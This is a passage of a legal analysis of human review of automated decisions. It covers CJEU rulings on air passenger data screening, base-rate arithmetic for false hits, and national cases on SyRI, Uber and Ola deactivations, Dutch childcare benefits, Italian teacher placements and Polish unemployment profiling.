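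Unlike a lender, which must explain a credit score to the applicant, a Passenger Information Unit has no duty under these articles to explain a hit to the passenger, so nothing obliges it to produce an explanation that its reviewers could also use. If reviewers are entitled to reasons, that right must come from the duty to review itself.

### Opinion 1/15 and La Quadrature du Net

The CJEU first dealt with the review of passenger hits in a case about an agreement the EU had negotiated to send PNR data to the Canadian authorities. In 2014 the European Parliament asked whether the agreement was compatible with the Charter. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) found in Opinion 1/15 that several parts were not, so the agreement could not enter into force in that form.

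The Court accepted automated screening of all passengers in principle. But it noted that the analysis used unverified data and models or criteria fixed in advance, so it would necessarily have some margin of error. The French government and the Commission had conceded this at the hearing. The Court added, citing the European Data Protection Supervisor, that the margin appeared to be significant.

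The Court of Justice required the models and criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and to identify people who might be under "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious transnational crime. The databases had to be reliable and up to date. Because errors would remain, a person also had to re-examine each positive result individually before the authorities took any measure against the passenger, and that measure could not be based "solely and decisively" on the automated result.

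The word "decisively" may be important. An official might add a formal sentence to a file so that the decision no longer rests solely on the computer, even though the computer's result still determines the outcome. If "decisively" adds something to "solely", the Court may have wanted to prevent this. But the Court wrote "solely and decisively", so a literal reader could conclude that only a measure meeting both descriptions is forbidden.

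The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2020) in La Quadrature du Net extended the requirement to telecommunications. A French law allowed the authorities to require telephone and internet providers to search traffic and location data for signs of a terrorist threat. The authorities chose the search parameters, and the providers applied them to all their customers.

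The Court of Justice of the European Union called this a particularly serious interference with fundamental rights. The analysis covered people without even a remote link to terrorism, and the data could reveal what they had been reading online. The Court allowed it only when a state faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and when a court or an independent body can review the order. It then repeated the rule from Opinion 1/15 almost word for word. Automated analysis necessarily has a margin of error, so a person must re-examine every positive result before the authorities act against someone, for example by collecting their data in real time.

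In Opinion 1/15, the Court had linked the re-examination to an article of the agreement with Canada. In 2020 it imposed the same duty on national law as a condition of lawful screening, so states could no longer treat individual review as an optional safeguard found only in certain texts.

In both rulings, the Court justified review by the risk of error, which implies that the reviewer must be able to find errors. She needs to know which data the software used, in case they are wrong, and which criterion the passenger matched, in case it catches innocent people. Without the criterion, she has to investigate the passenger from scratch. The Court did not say in either ruling that reviewers need this information. It required designers to build reliable models and reviewers to check each hit individually, but did not explain what the designers must tell the reviewers. It came closer to an answer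 in its 2022 ruling on the PNR Directive.

### Hits, confirmations and arrests

The European Commission's 2020 review reports that 0.25% of passengers across the EU were flagged in 2018 and 0.04% were passed on. Both shares more than doubled in 2019, to 0.59% and 0.11%. The Commission concluded that the systems produced targeted results and spared the vast majority of honest travellers. It also admitted that the national statistics were not standardised and could not support "hard quantitative analysis".

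Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung) publishes more detail in its answers to questions from members of parliament. *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) covers 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) has the newest figures. Germany counts cases, each of which can include several hits on the same passenger and flight, so its figures are only roughly comparable with those for the EU.

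| Per million passengers | Flagged | Passed on after review | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 2,500 | 400 | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 5,900 | 1,100 | 81% |
| Germany, 2024 | 1,394 | 585 | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 1,397 | 568 | 59% |

The German system flags fewer people, and its reviewers confirm more of the hits. One likely reason is that it compares more precise data. In August 2019, the system searched for wanted people by first name, surname and date of birth, and for documents by number, nationality and type, according to the Bundesregierung's *Fluggastdatenspeicherung und Übermittlung an das Bundeskriminalamt*.

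Most confirmed hits do not lead to an arrest. In 2025 the German system handled data on 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once, and reviewers forwarded 100,406 cases. The government also reports 76,204 transfers that concerned wanted objects, including stolen or lost documents, but has no statistics on their outcomes. In 12,819 cases, officers met the passenger and established that he or she was the wanted person. These cases led to 5,408 open checks, 2,848 inquiries into someone's whereabouts, 2,549 cases of covert checks or police observation, 1,556 arrests and 458 refusals of entry. The arrests amount to about nine per million passengers. Canada's results were similar. The CJEU cites 178 arrests among 28 million travellers between the EU and Canada in a year, or about six per million.

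The German arrests resulted from existing alerts, so they don't show how well pre-determined criteria find unknown suspects. Germany did not yet use such criteria in 2019. By October 2025 it had 83 in operation, 53 from the federal police, 27 from customs and three from the Federal Criminal Police Office. The oldest had been running for almost four years. In 2025 they produced 4,615 cases, fewer than 2% of the total. The government doesn't report separately how many of these the reviewers confirmed, although these are the hits for which an explanation matters most.

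The Commission relied partly on success stories. In one, a criterion flagged a man as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. Analysts checked his earlier journeys and found that he had often gone to the same place and tried to conceal it. Investigators later confirmed that he belonged to a violent extremist organisation. Stored bookings can therefore sometimes give a reviewer independent evidence. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, responded to the review that such a small number of cases had to be weighed against the mass of data processed. Success stories also can't show how often the same criteria flagged people who had done nothing.

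### The arithmetic for a million passengers

Even accurate software produces mostly false hits when it searches for something rare. Suppose that ten in every million passengers are involved in terrorism or serious crime and unknown to the police. The true number is unknown, but this is close to the German arrest rate. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of these offenders and only 0.5% of innocent passengers, which would be impressive given how little data a booking contains.

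The software then flags nine of the ten offenders. It also flags 0.5% of the other 999,990 passengers, or about 5,000 innocent people. The share of hits that are correct is:

correct hits ÷ all hits = 9 ÷ (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%

Only about one hit in 557 is correct, because so few passengers are offenders. Statisticians call the share of offenders among passengers the base rate, and a low base rate has the same effect on any test. Better detection barely helps, because finding all ten offenders would add just one correct hit. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the software flagged 0.05% of innocent passengers, there would be 500 false hits for every nine correct ones, but over 98% of those flagged would still be innocent.

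This also makes it hard to treat a hit from such a system as reasonable suspicion in itself. A judge would not grant a warrant to a police officer who said his source was wrong 556 times out of 557. Reasonable suspicion requires something beyond the hit, and under the directive the reviewer is the first person who can look for it.

If the reviewer keeps all nine offenders and correctly clears 95% of the innocent passengers, she still passes on 250 innocent people, who make up more than 96% of those she reports to the police. To report no more innocent people than offenders, she would have to clear about 99.8% of the innocent passengers.

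A high discard rate shows that reviewers don't approve everything, but not whether they discard the right hits. In 2019 reviewers across the EU passed on about 19% of hits. A reviewer who picked 19% of the 5,009 hits at random would match that figure, but would refer around 950 innocent people to the police and miss about seven of the nine offenders. To find out whether reviewers discard the right hits, somebody would have to follow up both the confirmed cases and a sample of the rejected ones.

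Database hits are easier to check, because a date of birth or passport number can quickly resolve many of them. The calculation is most worrying for hits from criteria and models, where there is no named person to compare the passenger with. For these hits, the reviewer has the booking, perhaps some earlier journeys, and whatever the unit tells her about why the software flagged the passenger.

The reviewer has limited time to make up for missing reasons with her own research. In mid-2026 the German unit had 100 filled posts at the Federal Criminal Police Office. If all 100 people did nothing but review hits, each would have handled about 2,470 of the 2025 cases, or eleven per working day. That would leave roughly 40 minutes per case, which is plenty of time to compare passport numbers but not enough to investigate a stranger's background. The staff also handled 7,120 requests for searches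 of stored data in 2025, so the actual time per case was probably shorter.

Reviewers may also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. If one hit in 557 is correct, a reviewer with that workload whose cases all came from criteria would see four or five real offenders a year. Staff of several units told the Commission that the police rarely told them what happened to the cases they had passed on. The police cited confidentiality, data protection and lengthy investigations.

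## 2018 to 2023: national cases in which reviewers or citizens could not see the reasons

Between 2018 and 2023, courts in France, Italy and the Netherlands had to decide what follows when an authority or a company cannot or will not give the reasons for a computer's result. The CJEU had told states to re-examine passenger hits by hand, but it had not settled what the reviewer must be able to see. The national courts faced a similar problem under constitutional law, administrative law, human rights law and the GDPR. The systems used for Dutch childcare benefits and in Polish job centres also show how staff handled results that came with little or no explanation.

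### France: the authority must be able to explain its algorithm

In 2018 the French parliament revised the data protection law of 1978 to fit the GDPR. The revision let public authorities make individual decisions based on an algorithm alone, which the original law had prevented them from doing with computer profiles. A group of senators referred the bill to the Constitutional Council, which checks French legislation against the constitution. Decision 2018-765 DC concerns the text of a law, so the Council had no particular system or reviewer to examine.

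The senators argued that an authority using an algorithm gives up its power to assess each person's situation. They worried most about algorithms that can revise their own rules, because the authority would no longer know which rules it had applied and nobody could publish those rules in advance.

The Council upheld the provision but read it narrowly. The algorithm may apply only rules and criteria that the authority, as controller, has defined beforehand. Each decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.

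The Council also required the controller to master the processing, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail and in an intelligible form how it was applied to her. It therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the controller's approval cannot be the sole basis of an administrative decision. The Council derived this limit on the technology from the duty to explain, a step that EU legislation had left open.

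However, a controller can formally approve a system without understanding it. An authority might retrain a large neural network every January and have a committee approve the new version. The specific ban would not apply, because the network does not revise itself without approval. The authority would probably still breach the general duty, because a committee that approved the network on its test results could not explain in detail why the network refused a particular applicant.

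Human review begins when the person complains to the authority. The official who handles the complaint may not rely exclusively on the algorithm, and a court can later demand the algorithm's characteristics. The Council did not give the official a right to an explanation, but an authority that has to be able to explain a result to the applicant should have little trouble explaining it to its own staff. A larger gap is that these conditions apply to decisions based solely on an algorithm, so an authority that has an official sign every decision might claim that they don't apply.

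### Italy: teachers sent to the wrong provinces

In 2016 the Italian education ministry used software to place new teachers and process transfer requests from existing ones. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, cites press reports that the software assigned at least 10,000 teachers to the wrong posts. Some teachers with autistic children had to move from Calabria, in the far south, to Prato in Tuscany.

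The ministry let the software match teachers with posts. A teacher could see her rank, the provinces she had asked for and the province she got, but not the rule that connected them. If a colleague with a lower rank had received a post near her home, she couldn't tell whether the cause was a programming error or a priority she had never heard of.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on the case of one group of teachers in April 2019. It accepted that software had advantages for a large, standardised procedure. But it treated the algorithm as a legal rule written in another language, subject to the ordinary principles of administration, including transparency, reasonableness and proportionality. The rule therefore had to be fully "knowable". Biber explains that this covers the decision procedure and the relevant data, so that people can verify whether the outcome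 meets the legal requirements. It doesn't necessarily require publishing the source code, which most teachers and judges wouldn't understand, but the ministry has to explain the technical formula in terms they can follow.

The Council of State held that the procedure was defective simply because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. The teachers did not have to show which line of code was wrong. This is important in practice because the people who most need to prove an error in a hidden rule usually have no access to it.

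In September 2019 the administrative court of Lazio, a lower court, went further in another teachers' case. It held that software could only assist an official and never replace one, however accurate it became. In December the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato) took a more moderate position in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), which decided the ministry's appeal against teachers in Calabria. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarises the court's view that an algorithm is a tool of administrative procedure, open to the same checks as any other. The court set out three principles. First, people have a right to know when an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Second, the algorithm must not discriminate. Third, the decision must not be exclusively automated, so the process must involve a person who can check the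 result and confirm or refute it.

The word "refute" is the most useful one for a reviewer. To refute a placement, an official must know what the correct placement would have been. She can work this out for one teacher in an afternoon if she has the ranking, the preferences, the vacancies and the rule. Without the rule, she may notice that the result looks harsh but can't tell whether it is wrong. The right to know the rule and the requirement of a human check therefore depend on each other, at least for a system of this type, even though the Council of State addressed the first mainly to citizens. Italy later wrote all three principles into its 2023 public procurement code.

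### SyRI: a human check that nobody outside could verify

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government tool for detecting possible benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Several public bodies pooled their records on a neighbourhood's residents. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education, pensions and health insurance. The Hague District Court remarks in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that it is hard to imagine personal data that would not qualify.

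In the first phase, a data agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. Each risk indicator earned points, with more for less likely indicators, and a total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit. One example from the legislative history was a person who rented several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time. The agency then restored the names on the hits and forwarded the data. In the second phase, analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate decided who was worth investigating. The minister then sent a "risk report" on each of those people to the participating bodies, and nobody had to notify the people concerned.

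Human analysts reviewed every SyRI hit before it went any further, much as the PNR Directive requires. They received the data behind the hit, and their own inspectorate had validated the model and could adjust it. The analysts may well have known exactly why the software had flagged someone. The bodies that received the reports had to tell the minister what came of them, which is more feedback than many passenger data reviewers get from the police.

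The State described the SyRI model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but refused to disclose the model or its indicators, even to the court, because people might adapt their behaviour. The Hague District Court therefore could not check the description. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation left room for it. It also could not verify how the model had been validated or what objective evidence linked garages to fraud.

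On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because the use of SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough. The court was particularly concerned about discrimination. The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and with so much data a model could link fraud to poverty or an immigration background. The court could not assess whether the safeguards dealt with this risk.

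The State cited the second phase as one of those safeguards, since the analysts looked for false positives and false negatives. The court considered this insufficient. The public could not see how the analysts made their final selection, the people concerned were not informed about it, and the data protection authority carried out only general supervision afterwards. The court also could not tell whether the analysts were sufficiently separate from other units of the inspectorate, which could itself take part in a fraud project.

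The judges objected that nobody outside could verify the analysts' review. They did not find that the analysts were careless or understood too little. So a reviewer who knows the reasons may still be an inadequate safeguard if she works for the body that wants the hits and never has to show anyone how she decided. The defect in the passenger data example is different, because the reviewer there sees only a score.

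The judgment is narrower than its reputation suggests. The claimants had argued that removing false positives did not amount to meaningful human intervention and that SyRI therefore breached Article 22 GDPR. The court agreed that a risk report significantly affected people but left the rest of this argument undecided. It did not reject risk profiles in general or order the State to hand over the model, and it distinguished earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had compared a limited set of data on objective grounds. It found that the legislation did not provide insight into the model, "or at least" other legal safeguards to compensate, which suggests that a thorough inspection by an independent body might have saved the legislation. The State did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

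### Uber and Ola: two reviewers and a symbolic act

A group of London drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam to find out how the companies' software treated them. Some had lost their Uber accounts, and the income that came with them, because Uber accused them of fraud.

Uber said its software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and staff on a specialised risk team then investigated under internal protocols, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber also said it deactivated a driver only when two members of the team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. EU Law Analysis (2021) notes that the dispute at first instance was mostly about whether such a decision could be "solely" automated. The district court accepted in 2021 that it was not.

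On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for all but one of the deactivated drivers. In one of three judgments issued that day, it held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". That standard comes from the European regulators' 2018 guidelines, but here the court applied it to a company that could name its reviewers and describe their job.

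Several facts counted against Uber. It had written in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions to deactivate users identified as fraudulent. Its letters to the drivers were very general and mentioned no specific conduct. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

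The court also mentioned that the team was based in Kraków. That seems the weakest point, since someone can read a file as carefully in Poland as in London. Distance matters more if the reviewer never talks to the driver. One of Uber's examples was "cancellation fraud", in which a driver repeatedly cancels rides within a short time. A driver whose passengers kept asking him to cancel would look much the same in the data, and the reviewer could only learn the reason by asking.

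The judges looked for evidence that a person had considered the case and found none. They did not examine what the reviewers saw on their screens or whether they understood the software's signal. A letter stating that the driver cancelled 14 rides on one evening, and why his explanation was not convincing, informs the driver and is also evidence that somebody read the file. A standard letter could be sent after two people had just clicked "agree". A company can presumably learn to write better letters without improving its reviews, so this test will catch careless companies more easily than those determined to get around it.

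The court also expected Uber to prove that the review was real. Drivers cannot observe what happens inside a risk team, so they would almost certainly have lost if they had needed to prove that the review was empty.

The finding mattered because the court limited the right to information about the logic of automated decisions, in Article 15(1)(h) GDPR, to solely automated decisions, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The drivers could therefore obtain the reasons only because the human review had been so poor. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for this information although the decision was not fully automated.

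Within that limit, the companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The judgments also covered less dramatic systems, such as Uber's matching of drivers with passengers and Ola's "fraud probability score", which WageIndicator lists among the subjects of the Ola case. Both companies invoked trade secrets, but the court ruled that these could not justify withholding everything, since partial disclosure would protect them well enough.

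In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to provide information in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union, ADCU, reported penalties of €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. CNIL's *Automated decisions* reports that automatic deactivations also figured in the Dutch regulator's 2026 fine of nearly €825 million.

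### Dutch childcare benefits: a score without reasons

The Dutch tax administration also paid childcare benefits, and from 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud. Employees manually checked applications with high scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International described the model as self-learning and reported that these employees received no information about why an application had scored highly.

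An employee in this position could still request the childcare contract, the invoices and proof of payment, and work out from these whether the family was entitled to the money, without needing the model's reasons. But she could not see that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

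The manual check could even make the discrimination harder to notice. Many families make small mistakes on complicated forms. If a model sends mainly foreign families to be checked, employees will find mistakes mainly among foreign families. Each finding may be correct, so the model seems to have been right to select those families. A reviewer would have to know the model's criteria, or see a sample of the applications it had passed, to realise that Dutch families were making the same mistakes without being checked.

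The administration often reclaimed a whole year's benefits over a minor error. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, many with large debts, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause of this harm. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of entire childcare agencies, and the harsh recovery rules turned a missing signature into a debt of thousands of euros. Better explanations of the scores would have exposed the use of nationality sooner but would not have changed those rules.

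### Poland: what an override rate can prove

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, and software calculated the profile from 24 items, such as age, education and reasons for seeking work. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, described the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Clients did not learn how the software scored their answers, and clerks did not necessarily know either.

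The clerk could change the result if she thought it was wrong. Clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

This figure is popular as proof that human review doesn't work, and on its own it proves very little. The share of results that reviewers change, or override rate, depends on three things: how often the system is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors the reviewer corrects (*d*), and what share of its correct results she changes by mistake (*f*):

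override rate = (*e* × *d*) + ((1 − *e*) × *f*)

The share of results that reviewers change doesn't show how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors reviewers correct, or how many correct results they change. If reviewers change 0.5% of results, the system might be wrong in 0.5% of cases, with reviewers correcting every error and nothing else. It might also be wrong in 20% of cases, with reviewers correcting one error in forty. Reviewers might even miss every error and change only a few correct results.

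The number becomes much more informative once someone has measured the error rate separately. Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the total number of results they changed, so:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If an audit finds that 5% of the profiles were wrong and clerks changed 0.5%, the clerks corrected at most a tenth of the errors. To measure the error rate, an authority could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the computer's result. This is hard to apply to Polish profiling, because a profile is partly an administrative category and it isn't obvious which one is "correct". Tracking who later finds work doesn't solve this either, since the profile determines who gets help.

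A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one, as the many discarded passenger hits illustrate. The rate can also omit interventions. A Polish clerk who wanted a client to get training could record a doubtful answer in the client's favour, and the software would then produce the profile she wanted without an override.

Clerks' descriptions of their work are stronger evidence than the percentage. Researchers who studied the system reported that clerks lacked the time to question results, feared their supervisors' reaction, or trusted the computer to be objective. These reasons are unrelated to whether the profile was right. Together with them, the low rate suggests token review in many cases, though it cannot show how many. The figures that Uber failed to produce would also have been limited evidence. A list of drivers who got their accounts back after a conversation would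 have shown that the risk team could change the outcome, which was the point in dispute, but not that it caught most of the software's mistakes.

In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down part of the legal basis for profiling at job centres because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, determined which data the centres could use. Its objection did not depend on whether clerks understood the scoring. Parliament abolished the profiles the following year.

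### Unlawful, or merely undisclosed?

In most of these cases, someone knew the reasons or could have found them out, but withheld them from the people who needed them. The consequences varied considerably.

| Case | Why people could not see the reasons | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Protected secrets, or rules that revise themselves | The algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision |
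| Italian teachers, 2019 | The ministry had not explained the rule | The placement procedure was defective |
| SyRI, 2020 | The State kept the model secret | The SyRI legislation had no binding effect |
| Uber and Ola, 2023 | The companies claimed trade secrets | They had to disclose factors and weights |
| Childcare benefits | Staff saw only a score | None for the missing reasons; the use of nationality was unlawful |
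| Polish profiling | The scoring rules were not public | None for the scoring; a statute had to define the data |

The difference comes partly from what the claimants asked for. The drivers wanted information and received an order for it, while the Dutch organisations wanted to stop SyRI. Public authorities also have a stricter duty than companies to justify what they do. The Advisory Division of the Dutch Council of State, in an opinion cited in the SyRI judgment, said that an administrative body cannot properly give reasons for its decisions if it relies even partly on a self-learning system it doesn't understand. A taxi company has no such general duty towards its drivers, so they had to rely on the GDPR.

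Disclosure could have fixed most of these defects. Italy's ministry could have explained its placement rule, and the Dutch State could have shown the SyRI model to the court or arranged for independent inspection. Of the four court cases, only the French decision clearly deals with a system that its own operator may be unable to explain. Ordering more disclosure would not help there, and the Council instead limited what the authority may use the system for. This limit is not a complete ban, because it leaves open whether such a system may advise an official who then makes the decision herself.

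## 2022: the Court of Justice rules out self-learning systems for passenger screening

The French Constitutional Council left open whether a self-learning system may advise an official who then makes the decision. On 21 June 2022, in Ligue des droits humains (case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this out for air passenger screening. The PNR Directive already required an official to check every hit, and the Court objected, among other things, to the effect a self-learning system would have on that check.

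### Ten questions from Belgium

In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the directive. Two years later the court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. Several concerned the directive's validity. The Belgian court asked whether the rules on which data airlines send, how the units analyse the data and how long they keep it were compatible with Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter. It also cited Article 52(1), which allows limits on such rights only if the limits are necessary and proportionate.

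In important cases, an Advocate General, who is an independent member of the Court, first publishes a proposed answer that does not bind the judges. Giovanni Pitruzzella published his in January 2022. According to the CJEU's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-817/19* (2022), he considered the automated processing of all passengers' data compatible with the rights to private life and data protection, but wanted much tighter limits on storing the data afterwards.

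The judges also upheld the directive, but with so many conditions that Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, called the result a "strange beast". Thönnes, who had earlier worked for a German organisation on a similar case, argues that the Court should have struck the directive down. Some of the conditions have no support in the directive's text, such as the cut in the ordinary storage period from five years to six months. This is also awkward for reviewers, because the directive still contains only a few lines about their task and most of the detail is in a judgment of about seventy pages.

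### How much depends on the review

In paragraphs 176 to 179 the Court described the screening as an automated comparison followed by an individual review. It repeated its earlier point about errors, this time calling the software's margin of error "fairly substantial". The unit's data protection officer, the supervisory authority and the national courts must all be able to examine whether the processing was lawful, in addition to the checks by the unit and the police.

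Earlier in the judgment, the Court accepted that many false hits could make the system unsuitable for its purpose, and said that its suitability depended essentially on the human verification working properly. Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula highlight this passage (paragraphs 123 and 124) in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Human review is therefore part of the legal justification for screening everybody. If reviewers can't do their job, it becomes hard to justify collecting the data.

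The same two writers object that the Court never said how many false hits would be too many. The parties had discussed the base-rate problem at the hearing, but the judgment doesn't address it. The Court relied on reviewers to correct an error of unknown size, and the units have to find enough staff to do it. Paragraph 180 requires states to give the units the necessary people and equipment but sets no figures.

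### Paragraphs 194 and 195

The directive lets units compare bookings with "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194 the Court inferred from this word that units may not use "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can modify the assessment "without human intervention or review". The exclusion expressly covers changes to the criteria and to their weights.

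A change of weights is easy to overlook because the list of criteria stays the same. Suppose Maria's score of 0.87 comes from a simple points table, which gives 0.30 for the route, 0.25 for booking late and 0.32 for paying in cash. The threshold is 0.80, so the software flags her. Over the next few weeks, reviewers clear many passengers who paid in cash, and the system lowers the value for cash to 0.19. Another passenger with the same booking now scores 0.74, so the software doesn't flag them.

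The new weight fails the Court's test because nobody fixed or approved it beforehand, even though it may well be better than the old one. If an official had looked at the same results and reduced the weight for cash to 0.19 herself, she would have been following paragraph 201, which requires revising the criteria regularly in the light of experience and reducing the number of false hits.

In paragraph 195, the Court also made an argument based on the technology's opacity, which later commentary usually presents as an argument about judicial remedies. Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, for instance, explains the exclusion by the loss of an effective remedy, since a passenger can't properly challenge a result if nobody can tell why the program flagged her. This is correct but leaves out the Court's first point, that such technology would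 be "liable to render redundant the individual review of positive matches", along with the monitoring of lawfulness. The Court then wrote that passengers may "also" lose their remedy under Article 47, particularly the chance to show that a result was discriminatory.

The Court uses the word "redundant" because, given the way artificial intelligence works, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a hit. The review would then still take place, but it would achieve very little. The word is a strange choice, since a check is normally redundant when the first result is so reliable that nobody needs a second one, and the Court plainly didn't think that of passenger screening.

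The Advocate General had made the connection more directly in point 228 of his Opinion. According to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, he wrote that human review can be effective only if it is possible to understand why the algorithm produced the match, and that self-learning systems cannot guarantee this. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, wondered at the time whether the judges would adopt this reasoning, and the Court later cited point 228 in both paragraphs.

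That is good evidence that the Court accepted a link between reviewing a hit and understanding it, but it worded the link cautiously. It said the technology "would be liable to" undermine the review, the reasons "might" be impossible to understand, and passengers "may" lose their remedy. It also did not specify who has to understand the reasons. If a data scientist at the unit could reconstruct a hit in two days, the hit would not be impossible to understand, but the explanation would come too late for a reviewer who had to decide before the plane landed.

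A self-learning system could also learn from its reviewers' mistakes, a danger the Court did not mention. Such a system needs feedback, and the most obvious source is the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers approve hits because they can't tell what is wrong with them, each approval is fed back as evidence that the hit was correct. Gerards, writing for Verfassungsblog, warns that a system that keeps learning from biased data can reinforce existing discrimination. Poor human reviews could make this worse.

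### What a reviewer has to verify

Under the directive alone, a reviewer had to find out whether the police needed to act. The Court added considerably to this. In paragraph 157, it limited the system to terrorism and serious crime with an objective link, even an indirect one, to air travel, and mentioned the individual review as a place to enforce that limit. A reviewer with a database hit therefore has to know what the alert is about. Smuggling drugs by plane clearly has such a link, but a bar fight that left someone badly injured may not.

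The Court also limited the databases that units may compare bookings with. Units had been free to use any "relevant" database, which could have included intelligence services' files. In paragraphs 182 to 192, the Court restricted them to databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for or have under alert, and ruled out using bookings for open-ended data mining. Interpol's database of lost documents, which produced Maria's hit, is permitted. The restriction helps reviewers because an alert about a named person or a numbered passport at least refers to something definite.

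The Court also addressed discrimination in the screening criteria. Paragraph 197 covers indirect as well as direct discrimination, so a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of a certain ethnic origin or religion at a particular disadvantage. Under paragraph 199, units should focus on what passengers actually do when they prepare and make a journey. Under paragraphs 203 and 204, the reviewer must exclude discriminatory results as well as false ones, and the unit must withhold a hit if it has reason to believe the processing led to discrimination.

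To detect indirect discrimination, the reviewer needs to know the criterion that flagged a passenger. For example, a rule that flags tickets bought for cash from small travel agencies might, in some cities, catch mostly members of one immigrant community because they are the agencies' main customers. Staff at the unit cannot simply count how many flagged passengers belong to that community, since the software filters out data on ethnicity. The filter protects passengers, but it also removes the easiest way to detect indirect discrimination. A reviewer who can read the rule may still suspect the problem.

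A reviewer who knows the rule can still be unfair. Thönnes and Vavoula cite research on "selective adherence", people's tendency to follow a computer's advice when it agrees with their stereotypes and to question it when it doesn't. A reviewer who distrusts passengers from a certain region may confirm those hits quickly and investigate the others carefully. If the police officers who receive the hits share this prejudice, the next check won't catch the mistake. Gerards criticises the judgment as a whole on similar grounds, arguing that letting people correct the machine from experience may replace one risk of discrimination with another.

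The Court responded by requiring member states, in paragraph 205, to adopt clear and precise rules to guide the reviewers, so that practice within a passenger information unit (PIU) is uniform. Thönnes and Vavoula read this as a demand for uniform practice across the member states, but the Court wrote "within the PIU", so a Belgian and a German unit could presumably still treat the same booking differently. In paragraph 206 the Court added that each unit must have "objective review criteria" for checking whether the suspicion is justified and whether there was discrimination.

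Thönnes found no examples of such review criteria in the judgment, and he doubts that any criteria could cope with so many false hits. His doubt is reasonable for hits from search rules or models, but it seems too pessimistic for database hits, where a simple rule such as "confirm only if name and date of birth both match" would eliminate many of the false ones.

A sensible review criterion might allow the reviewer to confirm one of those hits only if she finds a suspicious fact that the software has not already counted. To apply it, she has to know what the software counted. Suppose she has only Maria's score and opens the booking. She notices the cash payment, finds it odd and confirms the hit, thinking she has found independent support for the score. But the cash had already raised the score, so her review makes the case look stronger without adding anything to it. With a list of the factors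 behind the score, she would have looked for something else.

Paragraph 207 also requires documentation of all processing in the advance assessment, including the individual review, so that others can verify whether it was lawful. The Court didn't list what the documentation must contain, but an inspector could hardly verify a confirmed hit without a record of the criterion that produced it and the reviewer's reasons.

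The police must also take the reviewer's result into account and prefer it where it differs from the software's (paragraph 208). The two might differ if the software flagged someone for terrorism and the reviewer found signs only of drug smuggling. Paragraph 209 makes the police responsible for ensuring that both the automated processing and the individual review were lawful. An officer who receives only a name and the word "confirmed" cannot do that, so the police apparently must also receive the reasons for the hit.

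The Court did not require the reviewer to be independent. Police officers can work at a Passenger Information Unit on secondment, and in paragraph 245 the Court found that the units lack the independence needed to approve later requests for stored data, so a court or another independent body must approve them, except in urgent cases. For hits before a flight, the unit checks the results of its own software. There may be no practical alternative when the plane lands in a few hours, but protection then depends more on the written record and later checks by outsiders, much as the judges in the SyRI case would have wanted.

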